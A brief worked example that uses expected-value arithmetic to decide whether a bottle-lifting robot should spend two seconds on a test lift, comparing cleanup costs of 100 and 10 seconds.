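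If 5% of bottles are unexpectedly heavy, and a robot that lifts without checking drops those and takes 100 seconds to clean up each one, it loses 5 seconds per bottle on average, so a 2-second test lift is worth it. If a dropped bottle took only 10 seconds to pick up, the average loss would be half a second, and the robot should lift the bottle without testing.
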